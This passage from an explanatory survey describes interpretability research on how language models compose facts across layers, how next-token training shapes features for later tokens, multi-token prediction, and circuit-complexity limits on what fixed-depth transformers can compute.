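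The test of the first hop measured recall as the log probability that the logit lens gave to the first token of "Stevie Wonder" at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'". It compared recall with "Superstition" in the prompt to recall with another song, such as "Thriller", in its place. At the best layer, recall was higher with the original wording for 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance.

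For the second hop, they nudged the hidden state $h$ at the same position in the direction that raises recall fastest. If the model uses the bridge entity, its output should become more like its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". With $R$ for recall and $C$ for the similarity between the two outputs, the test is whether

$$\left.\frac{d}{d\alpha}\, C\big(h + \alpha\, \nabla R(h)\big)\right|_{\alpha = 0} > 0$$

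This held for 64%, 65% and 61% of prompts in the three models, from smallest to largest. So larger models were better at recalling the bridge entity but no better at using it.

The two tests both succeeded on the same prompt about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This adds little to the separate results, since two independent tests with success rates of 70% and 60% would both succeed 42% of the time.

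The results behind the average also varied widely between types of question. Yang and colleagues counted the evidence for a type as strong if both tests succeeded on more than 64% of its prompts (80% of 80%). In the largest model, up to 12 of the 52 types passed. Questions asking for the national anthem of the country led by a given president, for example, passed at every model size.

The second test measures only the direction in which a tiny change moves the output, so it can detect a path through the bridge entity even if that path contributes little to the answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the path they looked for may not be the one that mostly determines the output.

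### Where each hop happens

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) looked for the layers at which each hop happens in six Llama and Pythia models. The researchers used *Patchscopes* to get the model to describe its own hidden state. They wrote a second prompt that listed entities with short descriptions and ended in a placeholder "x". They then copied the hidden state into the position of the "x", and the model continued with the name of whatever entity it could extract. This method can reveal an entity at layers where the logit lens does not yet rank its name highly.

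To exclude shortcuts, they dropped any question that the model could answer with part of it missing, for example from "The spouse of *Imagine* is". Where the model answered the full question correctly, they usually found this sequence:

1. In fairly early layers, the hidden state at "Imagine" comes to encode John Lennon.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token, "is".
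3. In later layers, the hidden state at "is" comes to encode Yoko Ono.

In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 7.7 on average and the answer at layer 16.9. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, the averages were 27.1 and 30.7. Patchscopes detected the bridge entity at the end of its description in only 46–75% of correctly answered questions. In the rest, the model may have reached the answer another way, or the method may have missed the entity.

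This sequence suggests why a model might store both facts and still fail to combine them. Suppose a model can look up people's spouses only in layers 10 to 20. If it identifies Lennon at layer 8, it can then look up his wife, but if it identifies him at layer 22, the layers that could have done so have already run.

Biran and colleagues tested this with *back-patching*. They took questions that required combining two facts and that a model got wrong although it knew each fact separately. They recorded a hidden state at a later layer, then ran the question again with that state inserted at an earlier layer. The layers in between could then use a result that had originally been computed only after they had run. This corrected 32–66% of the errors, depending on the model and the token they patched.

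Those percentages are best-case figures, because they count an error as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A model with 40 layers has 780 pairs. A fair comparison would also count how often unrelated changes to the hidden state give the right answer within the same number of attempts.

Late resolution of the first hop probably explains some errors, but not all. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model succeeded and at 11.9 when it failed. But in Llama 2 13B and Pythia-6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier when the model failed.

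*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes several other studies that found the bridge entity in earlier layers and its use in later ones. It also describes work in which models carried out the parts of compound instructions at different depths.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Reading entities from hidden states shows when they become available, but not whether later steps use them. *Attribution graphs* can trace those steps. They start from the stand-in model that Ameisen and colleagues built, which replaces the MLPs with more interpretable units called features. For a single prompt, the researchers add terms that correct the stand-in's errors and use the original model's attention weights, so that the stand-in reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt.

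With attention held fixed, the input to any feature $t$ is a simple sum over earlier features, token embeddings and correction terms:

$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is how active the earlier unit $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. Each term in the sum becomes an arrow in the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the unimportant ones. This typically removes nine tenths of the features, and the graph then explains about a fifth less of the behaviour. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

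The stand-in may still reach the same output by a different route, so researchers check the arrows by changing features in the original model.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates a group of features that promote the names of capitals. Together, the Texas features and this group promote "Austin".

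When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened, the features that promote capitals hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

In the most informative test, the researchers replaced the intermediate result. They suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain the answer. The later step must take the state as its input, and it also works with a different state. This is much stronger evidence of composition than the order in which entities become readable.

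The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas features to Austin features, so the model reached the same answer by two routes at once, one through Texas and one directly to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes in almost every prompt they examined.

The model also uses intermediate results in arithmetic. When it completes `(4 + 5) * 3 ==` with 27, features for the sum of 4 and 5 promote "9" as the output. Because the context shows that another step follows, these features also activate others that use the 9 in the multiplication.

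In a third example, the model prepared a rhyme several tokens before using it, and wrote the line to end in it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. In 25 randomly chosen poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the new line ended in the chosen word 70% of the time.

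Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their examples as cases where the method succeeded. The examples show that composition occurs in this model, but not how common it is. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since collaborated with Anthropic to replicate and extend this type of research.

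### When the answer becomes readable first

If a model resolves the hops strictly in order, the bridge entity should become readable before the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this on questions with up to four hops, using Patchscopes on GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. They compared the layer at which the first bridge entity becomes readable, at the end of the question's subject, with the layer at which the answer becomes readable, at the last token. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on questions it answered correctly:

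| Hops | First bridge entity, average layer | Answer, average layer | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

The average order for two-hop questions matches what Biran and colleagues found, but it reverses for four-hop questions. Even among the two-hop questions where both entities were readable, the answer came first in more than a third.

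Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many associated facts at once, including possible answers, and that attention in deeper layers then selects among them. For example, the question "What is the official language of the country where the author of *Don Quixote* was born?" can be answered in steps, from the book to Cervantes, then to Spain, then to Spanish. But "Don Quixote" and "language" may be enough to activate "Spanish" directly.

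They express the probability of the right answer as a sum over routes. With only the two main routes, a chain of $n$ hops and direct recall, the sum is

$$P(\text{answer}) \approx c \cdot p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n + d \cdot q$$

where $c$ and $d$ are the probabilities that the model takes the chain or the direct route, $p_i$ is the probability that hop $i$ succeeds, and $q$ is the probability that direct recall gives the right answer. If each hop succeeds with probability 0.8, a chain of two succeeds 64% of the time and a chain of four only 41%. So direct recall should matter more as the number of hops grows, which fits the table.

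But the evidence for a reversal is weaker than the table suggests. When applied to early layers, Patchscopes sometimes produces common entities such as countries and cities, which can match the answer by chance. When Liu and colleagues filtered out suspicious outputs, the average gap on four-hop questions shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 with one filtering method and 0.8 with another. In GPT-J, the answer to four-hop questions still became readable about four layers after the first bridge entity.

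Liu and colleagues also replaced hidden states with corrupted ones to test whether early recall affects the output. In GPT-J, corrupting early hidden states at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than corrupting those at the subject. In Llama 3 8B, it had much less effect than corrupting those at the subject. So the early answer at the last token seems to have less influence on the output in Llama 3 8B, the model where the average order reverses.

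These results are evidence that entities do not always appear in the order of the hops, but they do not show that models ignore bridge entities. Claude 3.5 Haiku had both a direct recall path and a path through the bridge entity, and replacing the bridge entity changed the answer.

### Why knowing both facts is not enough

A model can also fail to combine two facts even when their order is right. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned the separate facts and could usually combine them by writing out the steps. But when they had to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born, they did no better than chance, even though their training included 450 other cases with the combined answer.

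Balesni and colleagues point out that the order of the layers cannot be the only cause. If a model stored facts at random depths, the first fact would be in an earlier layer than the second about half the time, so the model should get about half the questions right. They also trained Llama 3 8B to store the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts in higher ones, but its accuracy remained at chance.

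The models often succeeded when one fact was invented and the other came from their original training. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. They also succeeded when both facts were invented and appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation based on an eight-layer transformer that they trained from scratch. Its training data contained 40,000 facts that linked made-up entities, and 273,600 two-hop questions with answers. All the facts appeared on their own, but they kept 5% of them out of the two-hop questions. They then tested new combinations:

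| First fact used in two-hop training | Second fact used in two-hop training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Succeeds |
| No | Yes | Succeeds, after longer training |
| Yes | No | Fails |
| No | No | Fails |

So what mattered was whether the model had practised using the *second* fact as part of a chain.

By layer 5, the model had identified the bridge entity, which links the two facts needed for the answer. Zhang and colleagues replaced the hidden state at that layer with one for the same entity from a different fact. Early in training, the model usually then answered incorrectly. Later in training, it usually still answered correctly, and this change coincided with its improvement on new combinations of facts. The model had learned to represent an entity in a similar way whichever first fact identified it, so later layers could use the result.

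The model's difficulty with two-hop questions arose in its upper layers. When the model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer, and the upper layers only need to convert it into an output. As evidence, Zhang and colleagues found that a linear map could predict the final hidden state from the one at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but less well for two-hop questions. If a fact has appeared only on its own during training, the upper layers have never learned to apply it to a bridge entity that the lower layers have identified.

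They tested this diagnosis by making the model run the same four layers twice. The second run can then apply the weights that store the single facts to the bridge entity found in the first. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact was new to two-hop questions and to 84% when both were. With sentences based on real facts, the same design reached 79% and 66% in these two cases. This resembles back-patching, which also feeds a later layer's result back into earlier layers.

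The explanation would also fit the invented facts about Russ and Hay. The models' training text probably included many examples that used Python's creator as a second hop, while Hay's birthplace appeared only as a separate fact. Putting the second facts in higher layers would not help if those layers had learned to respond to Hay's name only when it appeared in the text, and not when the model had inferred "Hay" from "Russ". This is a conjecture, because Zhang and colleagues did not examine those models.

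### How far composition goes, and what averages miss

Newer models chain facts much better than the models in most of these experiments. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) used chains of largely unrelated facts, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Always giving the most likely answer would score below 5%, so shortcuts are unlikely to explain high scores.

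Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. On three-hop questions they scored 3.9% and 34%, and on four-hop questions every model was at or near chance. Gemini's prompts included the numbers 1 to 300 after the question. Without those numbers, it scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three. There is also a small chance that Gemini sometimes produced reasoning that Greenblatt could not see.

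Greenblatt also asked models to add the answers to several factual questions. The models did better on these sums than on multi-hop questions with the same number of facts. A model can recall the facts for a sum in parallel, so part of the difficulty of multi-hop questions probably comes from needing one answer before starting on the next.

The case for composition is therefore strong for some two-step chains and weaker for longer ones. The best causal evidence comes from replacing Texas with California and from small models trained on data that researchers controlled. Greenblatt's results suggest that some models can manage three steps, but Greenblatt measured only the answers, so the results do not show how the models do it.

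Average measurements could easily miss this. The depth score of Csordás and colleagues, for instance, counts only effects on later tokens, while the second hop in the experiments by Biran and colleagues usually happened at the last token of the question. In Llama 3 70B, both hops typically finished within the first half of the layers, which is compatible with later layers mostly refining the prediction. Lindsey and colleagues report a similar pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the important features at earlier tokens often lie only in early layers, while those at the last token extend through all the layers.

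Averages can also make composition look more orderly than it is. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate fact in a two-hop question became readable before the answer on average, but the answer became readable first in 37% of the questions. To find out how much of a model's depth is used for composition, researchers would need to repeat tests like the Texas swap on many tokens of ordinary text, including those where no chain of facts is obvious in advance.

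## How next-token training teaches features the next token does not need

Suppose a story contains the sentence "She hid the keys in the drawer." The token after "drawer" is a full stop, as it would be after "basket", so information about where the keys are does not help predict it. That information helps only later, for instance in predicting the word after "To get the keys back, she opened the". Training scores each prediction on a single token, yet models often seem to compute information that only later predictions need.

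Rofin and colleagues call a feature useless at a given position if a model could predict the next token there optimally without computing it. They explain that such features can still form because the prediction at that position is not the only training signal that shapes its hidden state. Later tokens can attend to the hidden state, and the weights that produce it are also used at every other position.

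### Three routes for the training signal

The *gradient* gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and the training algorithm computes it by working backwards from each prediction through the steps that led to it. To separate the routes, Rofin and colleagues pick one hidden state $r$, at position $i$ after some layer. Let $\nabla L_j$ be the gradient of the loss on the prediction made at position $j$. Let $\nabla L_j^{\text{stop}}$ be the same gradient computed as if $r$ were a constant, which blocks every path through $r$. The total then splits exactly into three parts:

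$$\nabla L = \underbrace{\nabla L_i - \nabla L_i^{\text{stop}}}_{\text{direct learning}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j>i}\left(\nabla L_j - \nabla L_j^{\text{stop}}\right)}_{\text{pre-caching}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j}\nabla L_j^{\text{stop}}}_{\text{circuit sharing}}$$

*Direct learning* comes from the prediction at the token itself. *Pre-caching* comes from later predictions that use $r$ through attention. *Circuit sharing* covers all paths that do not pass through $r$.

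Take the four tokens "The keys to the", which continue with "cabinet", and let $r$ be the hidden state at "keys" after the first layer. The paths sort as follows:

| Prediction | Path back to the weights | Part |
|---|---|---|
| "to", made at "keys" | through $r$ | direct learning |
| "the", made at "to" | through attention to "keys", then $r$ | pre-caching |
| "cabinet", made at the second "the" | through attention to "keys", then $r$ | pre-caching |
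| "keys", made at the first "The" | cannot reach $r$, which comes later | circuit sharing |
| any of the four | through the first-layer hidden state of another token | circuit sharing |

Circuit sharing can still change $r$, because the first layer uses the same weights at all four tokens. If training changes those weights to improve a prediction elsewhere, the hidden state at "keys" changes too.

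### Blocking one route at a time

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) introduced *myopic training*, which blocks pre-caching. A token can still attend to earlier tokens, but its prediction error cannot change how the model computes the earlier tokens' hidden states. To block circuit sharing, Rofin and colleagues used one set of weights for the first part of a sequence and another for the rest. They tested both methods on two artificial tasks with two-layer transformers.

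In *Majority*, a sequence starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three. The next ten come from whichever token was most frequent in the first part. In *Conditioned Majority*, they come from whichever token most often followed "A". The table gives the accuracy on the first token of the second part:

| Pre-caching | Weights | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| allowed | same throughout | 1.00 | 0.99 |
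| allowed | separate for each part | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| blocked | same throughout | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| blocked | separate for each part | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Conditioned Majority needs two steps, much like an induction head. The first layer has to mark each token that follows an "A", and the second layer has to find the marked tokens and count them. The marks don't improve predictions in the random part, because random tokens can't be predicted. Only errors in the second part can train the first layer to make the marks, and this requires gradients to pass back through attention, which myopic training blocks. Majority doesn't need this preparation, because a single attention step can count the tokens when the model has to answer.

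Even in Majority, the models represented the most frequent token so far while they were still processing random tokens. Probes decoded this feature less reliably when both routes were blocked than when either was open.

### Squares that do not affect the next move

Blocking a route changes the whole model, so Rofin and colleagues also measured how much each route contributes during ordinary training. They train a model, fit a probe to find the direction $w$ that encodes a feature, and then repeat the training run exactly. At each step of the second run, they compare the current weights $\theta$ with the final weights $\theta^*$:

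$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w \cdot r_\theta - w \cdot r_{\theta^*}\right)^2$$

$R$ is large when the feature is far from its final form. The *influence* of a route is the total amount by which its part of the gradient reduces $R$ over training.

They applied this to a six-layer version of Othello-GPT. A square counts as useful if turning over its disc would change the set of legal next moves. These are the 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each route:

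| Route | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, direct learning has no detectable effect, and most of the signal comes from circuit sharing. A disc that makes no difference now may determine which moves are legal ten moves later, and the same weights track it at both points. This would explain why Othello models represent useless squares, but less reliably than useful ones. Blocking pre-caching made training less stable and move prediction worse, and probes recovered much less of the board.

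The influence figures come from a single training run and cover only the 16 central squares at every fourth move. They also vary a lot between stages of the game.

### How much language models prepare

Artificial tasks can force a model to prepare for later tokens, but ordinary text may not. Wu and colleagues contrast pre-caching with the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, in which a model computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same information happens to help predict later ones.

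The first experiment confirmed that transformers prepare for later tokens when a task requires it. Each input is a random number $x$. With probability $p$, the correct output is the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten inputs, and otherwise it is the current input. A two-layer model does best by computing each sine as its input arrives, before it needs the value. Models with ordinary training learned to do this and had errors between 0.003 and 0.096. Models with myopic training had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Ordinary models computed the sines in advance even at $p = 0.01$, where about 90% of them are never needed.

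The difference was much smaller on text. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier tokens reached 5.33. So the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

Wu and colleagues also found that the gap grew with model size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. These models had already had ordinary training before the comparison began, so part of the gap may reflect how hard it was for larger models to unlearn preparation they already did.

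Rofin and colleagues found a far larger gap in a tiny four-layer model that they trained on simple children's stories. Its loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This does not fit the idea that only large models prepare for later tokens. The two experiments differ in text, model size and amount of training, and it is unclear which of these differences matters.

The story model shows more clearly which features depend on preparation. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well with and without pre-caching, and at every layer direct learning influenced these features more than pre-caching did. This makes sense because knowing that a word is an adjective helps to predict the next word. It is therefore not very surprising that next-token training teaches simple syntax.

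For another feature, by contrast, pre-caching had more influence than direct learning in the two middle layers. This feature, which the researchers tested for in the model's hidden states, was how far into the full story each token was. The model received 64-token pieces cut from random points in the stories, so it could infer this only from the content.

### Features that act late in a larger model

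Repeating the training of a large model would cost too much, so Rofin and colleagues used a substitute for Gemma 2 2B. They took 14,565 features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that splits hidden states into many features, each active on few inputs. They removed one feature at a time at a single token $i$ and measured how much the model's prediction of each following token $j$ changed. If $d_j$ is that change, the ratio

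$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

is high for features that mainly affect later predictions and low for those that mainly affect the next one.

The most extreme ratios, both high and low, tended to belong to features for code, mathematics or text structure. The highest, about 13,700, belonged to a feature for class and method definitions in programs. A feature for the article "An", which affects the next word, had one of the lowest, about 0.01. Strengthening features with high ratios made the model write more code and punctuation, while strengthening features with low ratios had no such clear effect.

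Programs contain many long-range dependencies, such as an opening bracket that needs a closing one. But a very high ratio can also arise because $d_{i+1}$ is almost zero, which happens whenever the next token is certain, and code has many such tokens. The ratio also describes only the finished model, so it is indirect evidence about how the features formed. Another language model classified which features were formal, using automatically generated descriptions.

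Rofin and colleagues trained a linear map on Gemma's hidden states to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. The map relied less on features with high ratios than on those with low ones, which again supports breadcrumbs. The result does not rule out planning in particular cases, such as the rhymes that Claude 3.5 Haiku prepared in advance.

### When later tokens stop teaching

Pre-caching depends on an earlier hidden state being able to improve later predictions. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) built a task in which the training signal for pre-caching disappears.

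The model gets a graph in which several arms run outwards from a start node. The input lists the links in random order and names the start and a goal at the end of one arm. The model has to write out the path between them. Only the first step requires a choice, because after that each node has a single link leading onwards. The model could choose correctly by tracing the path back from the goal.

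In training, however, the model receives the correct earlier nodes before each prediction, which is called *teacher forcing*. To predict the third node, it only has to look up the link that starts at the second. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, it predicts the later nodes with almost no error, so training on them no longer teaches it to find the route in advance.

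That leaves only the first node as a source of signal, and the signal is poor. Tracing an arm back takes several look-ups in a row, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. If the model has $c$ candidate operations for each of $l$ steps, there are $c^l$ combinations, and getting most of the steps right earns no credit.

The models fitted 200,000 training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs they chose the correct arm about as often as chance. Both GPT-2 Large and Mamba, which is not a transformer, failed this way. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a wrong first node, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, as expected if they had learned the cheat. Models trained to write the path backwards from the goal learned the task easily.

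*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) shows that small changes to the task make it learnable, so this is not a general failure of next-token training. One change is to hide some of the earlier nodes during training, so the model has to follow two or more links to predict a later node. This gives it practice with parts of the full search. These fixes worked less well on larger graphs.

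Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that the same problem could affect story writing, where an author may choose an early conflict with its resolution in mind. Frydenlund points out that they did not test this. Ordinary text is also much more varied than these graphs, so a shortcut that removes the signal in one passage may not work in the next.

### Training on several tokens at once

In *multi-token prediction*, the model has extra outputs that predict tokens further ahead from the same position. A feature that helps predict only those later tokens can then lower the loss at that position, so the model can learn it directly.

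Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, using graphs with two arms of five nodes. With half a million training examples, models that predicted one extra token reached 100% accuracy, while next-token models stayed at 50%. The extra target also usually helped on binary trees, where the path branches at every step and the cheat does not work. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy many conditions at once, accuracy rose from 10% to 87% when models predicted seven tokens. On an arithmetic puzzle, it rose only from 60% to 65%.

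They also proved why the extra target matters for a simplified two-layer transformer on the smallest such graph. The solution works backwards from the goal, with the first layer fetching the goal and the second finding the link that leads to it. Under next-token training, the first layer gets its training signal only through the second, which initially averages over all positions. The correct next node is never at the goal's position, so training lowers the first layer's attention to that position. The extra output reads from the first layer and is trained to predict the goal, so it raises that attention.

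Training a model to predict further ahead can also teach it the wrong thing. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, found that such training brings the hidden states of two histories closer together when the histories share a token two steps ahead, even if their next tokens differ. A belief state also merges histories, but only if their whole futures match. In one example, a small linear model was trained only on the routes A–C–E and B–D–E. Predicting two steps ahead also strengthened the step from A to D, which never occurred in the data.

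The benefit for language is modest so far. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, trained models with up to 1.2 billion parameters and found that most of the extra training signal is noise. Let $p$ be the early prediction of a token, $q$ the model's ordinary prediction of the same token once it has the ones before it, and $x$ the actual token, written as 1 for that token and 0 for all others. The error that training corrects is

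$$p - x = (p - q) + (q - x)$$

The first part moves the early prediction towards the model's own later and better-informed one. The second part depends on which token happened to occur, and much of that is unpredictable. It made up about 80% of the extra gradient in the shared layers. Teoh therefore also trained a "soft" version without it there. These are the results at 1.2 billion parameters:

| | Next token only | Standard multi-token | Soft multi-token |
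|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 |
| Average accuracy on general tests | 56.8% | 56.8% | 57.3% |
| Programming problems solved within 64 attempts | 39.0% | 40.9% | 43.9% |
| Competition mathematics | 24.8% | 23.2% | 25.0% |

The last two rows come from models trained further on code or mathematics. Both multi-token versions predicted the next token slightly worse than the ordinary model but did better at programming. So a lower next-token loss does not always mean more useful features, although the differences are small and come from one model of each kind. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also found that extra token targets harm next-token prediction. It instead trains the model to predict its own next hidden state. With this training, the model solved close to 100% of the graphs with arms at every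 size tested.

Teoh lists DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the many large models that now use multi-token prediction. Next-token training alone does not fully explain what these models learned before instruction tuning.

### Predicting which features will form

The three-way split traces the training signal for features that have already formed. To measure influence, Rofin and colleagues need a direction from the finished model and then a second training run, so they cannot predict which features a model will learn.

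The split also does not explain why a feature works on new text, because a model learns shortcuts through the same routes. The ordinary model for Conditioned Majority was 99% accurate, but none of the routes clearly influenced the feature it was supposed to need. Rofin and colleagues suspect that it had learned a less robust solution. According to *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026), researchers still do not fully understand why token prediction produces representations that help with other tasks.

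The proof by Huang and colleagues predicts which mechanism will form and why, but only under strong simplifications. It assumes that the two layers are trained one after the other and that part of their structure is fixed beforehand. Huang and colleagues leave deeper transformers and other kinds of graph as open problems.

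## What a fixed number of layers can and cannot compute

Training can only find methods that fit into the model's layers. But a network can finish some seemingly sequential tasks in far fewer steps by working on many parts of the chain at once. GPT-2, with its 48 layers, might therefore complete some tasks in one pass even if they appear to need 49 dependent steps. For other tasks, complexity theorists believe that no fixed number of layers is enough once the input gets long.

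### Why a transformer is a shallow circuit

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns some bits into one bit. Its *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. As *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) explains, depth corresponds to running time on an ideal parallel computer, because gates at the same level can all work at once.

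The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a set number of their inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow with the input length $n$, but no faster than a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$. A single simple program must also construct the circuit for every input length, because otherwise the circuits could have the answers to hard problems built in.

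Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers falls within TC⁰ if the bits it uses for each number grow at most in proportion to $\log n$. Roughly, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. Many operations in a layer involve only a few numbers, such as multiplying one entry of a query by one entry of a key. For 1,024 tokens, $\log_2 n$ is 10. Two 10-bit numbers have $2^{20}$ possible combinations, which is $n^2$. A circuit can have a separate gate for each combination, so a few levels of gates are enough.
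2. Attention also adds up contributions from as many as $n$ tokens. Threshold gates can count, and this lets them add $n$ short numbers in a fixed number of levels.
3. One layer therefore needs a fixed number of levels, however long the text is. A stack of $L$ layers needs $L$ times as many, which is still a fixed number.

The assumptions are realistic. A standard model's depth does not change with its input, and many models compute with 16-bit numbers, which is fewer bits than $\log_2$ of a million (about 20). Making the model wider does not help much. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows as a power of the input length.

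### What probably lies beyond one pass

To show that a task is too hard for such a transformer, one also has to show that it lies outside TC⁰. Nobody has managed this for the tasks that matter most here. Theorists cannot even rule out that TC⁰ equals NC¹, the class of problems for which circuits need a depth proportional to $\log n$ if each gate takes only a few inputs. Most believe that TC⁰ is smaller. On that and similar conjectures, no transformer of fixed depth can do the following for inputs of every length:

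- *Track a state through many changes.* Five books stand on a shelf, the text describes a long series of rearrangements, and the question is their final order.
- *Find out whether two things are connected.* The text lists links between places, and the question is whether any route leads from one to another.
- *Draw every conclusion from a set of rules.* The rules have the form "if A and B, then C". This is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

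The last two tasks resemble following an argument, but the limits apply to exact answers on arbitrarily long inputs, so they do not prevent a model from following the three-sentence ferry argument.

AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, so these conjectures need checking against the new results. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, discusses the main results on the blog Computational Complexity, and none of them decides whether TC⁰ equals NC¹. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) refutes a conjecture about how long it takes to solve 3-SAT, but the depth limits do not depend on that conjecture. *Open No More* (2026) proves that randomness adds no power to computations with very little memory, but this does not separate such computations from TC⁰.

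The closest result, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), separates two classes of circuits that add and multiply numbers. Fortnow points out that it does not imply the corresponding separation for Boolean circuits and provides no technique for the traditional classes. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), he still sees no real explanation of why neural networks are so powerful.

The conjectures behind the depth limits have been neither proved nor refuted. The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis is a reason to be cautious about them, because theorists had relied on that hypothesis since 1999 to derive many hardness results.

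### Following eight links in three rounds

Suppose a text says that A reports to B, B reports to C, and so on up to I. Who is eight levels above A? Following one link at a time takes eight steps, but *pointer doubling* takes three rounds. Each person starts with a pointer to their manager. In every round, all of them at once replace their pointer with the pointer of the person it leads to:

$$p_{r+1}(x) = p_r(p_r(x))$$

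If I, who has no manager, points to itself, the pointers change like this:

| Person | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | E | I |
| B | C | D | F | I |
| C | D | E | G | I |
| D | E | F | H | I |
| E | F | G | I | I |
| F | G | H | I | I |
| G | H | I | I | I |
| H | I | I | I | I |

In round 3, A's pointer leads to E, and E's pointer already leads to I. After $r$ rounds a pointer covers $2^r$ links, so 1,000 links take only 10 rounds. This method takes extra work because it must also compute E's four-link pointer, although nobody asked about E.

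An attention head can carry out one round. The query is the name a token's pointer currently contains, the keys are the names at other tokens, and the values are the pointers stored at those tokens.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied such chains in the *k-hop induction heads* task, which repeats the induction head's step $k$ times. In the sequence "b c a b d a", the first hop goes from the last "a" to the earlier "a" and gives the "b" after it. The second hop goes from that "b" to the earlier "b" and gives the "c" after it, so the answer for two hops is "c". They proved that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough for $k$ hops, which is two layers for one hop, as in the ordinary induction head, and five for eight hops.

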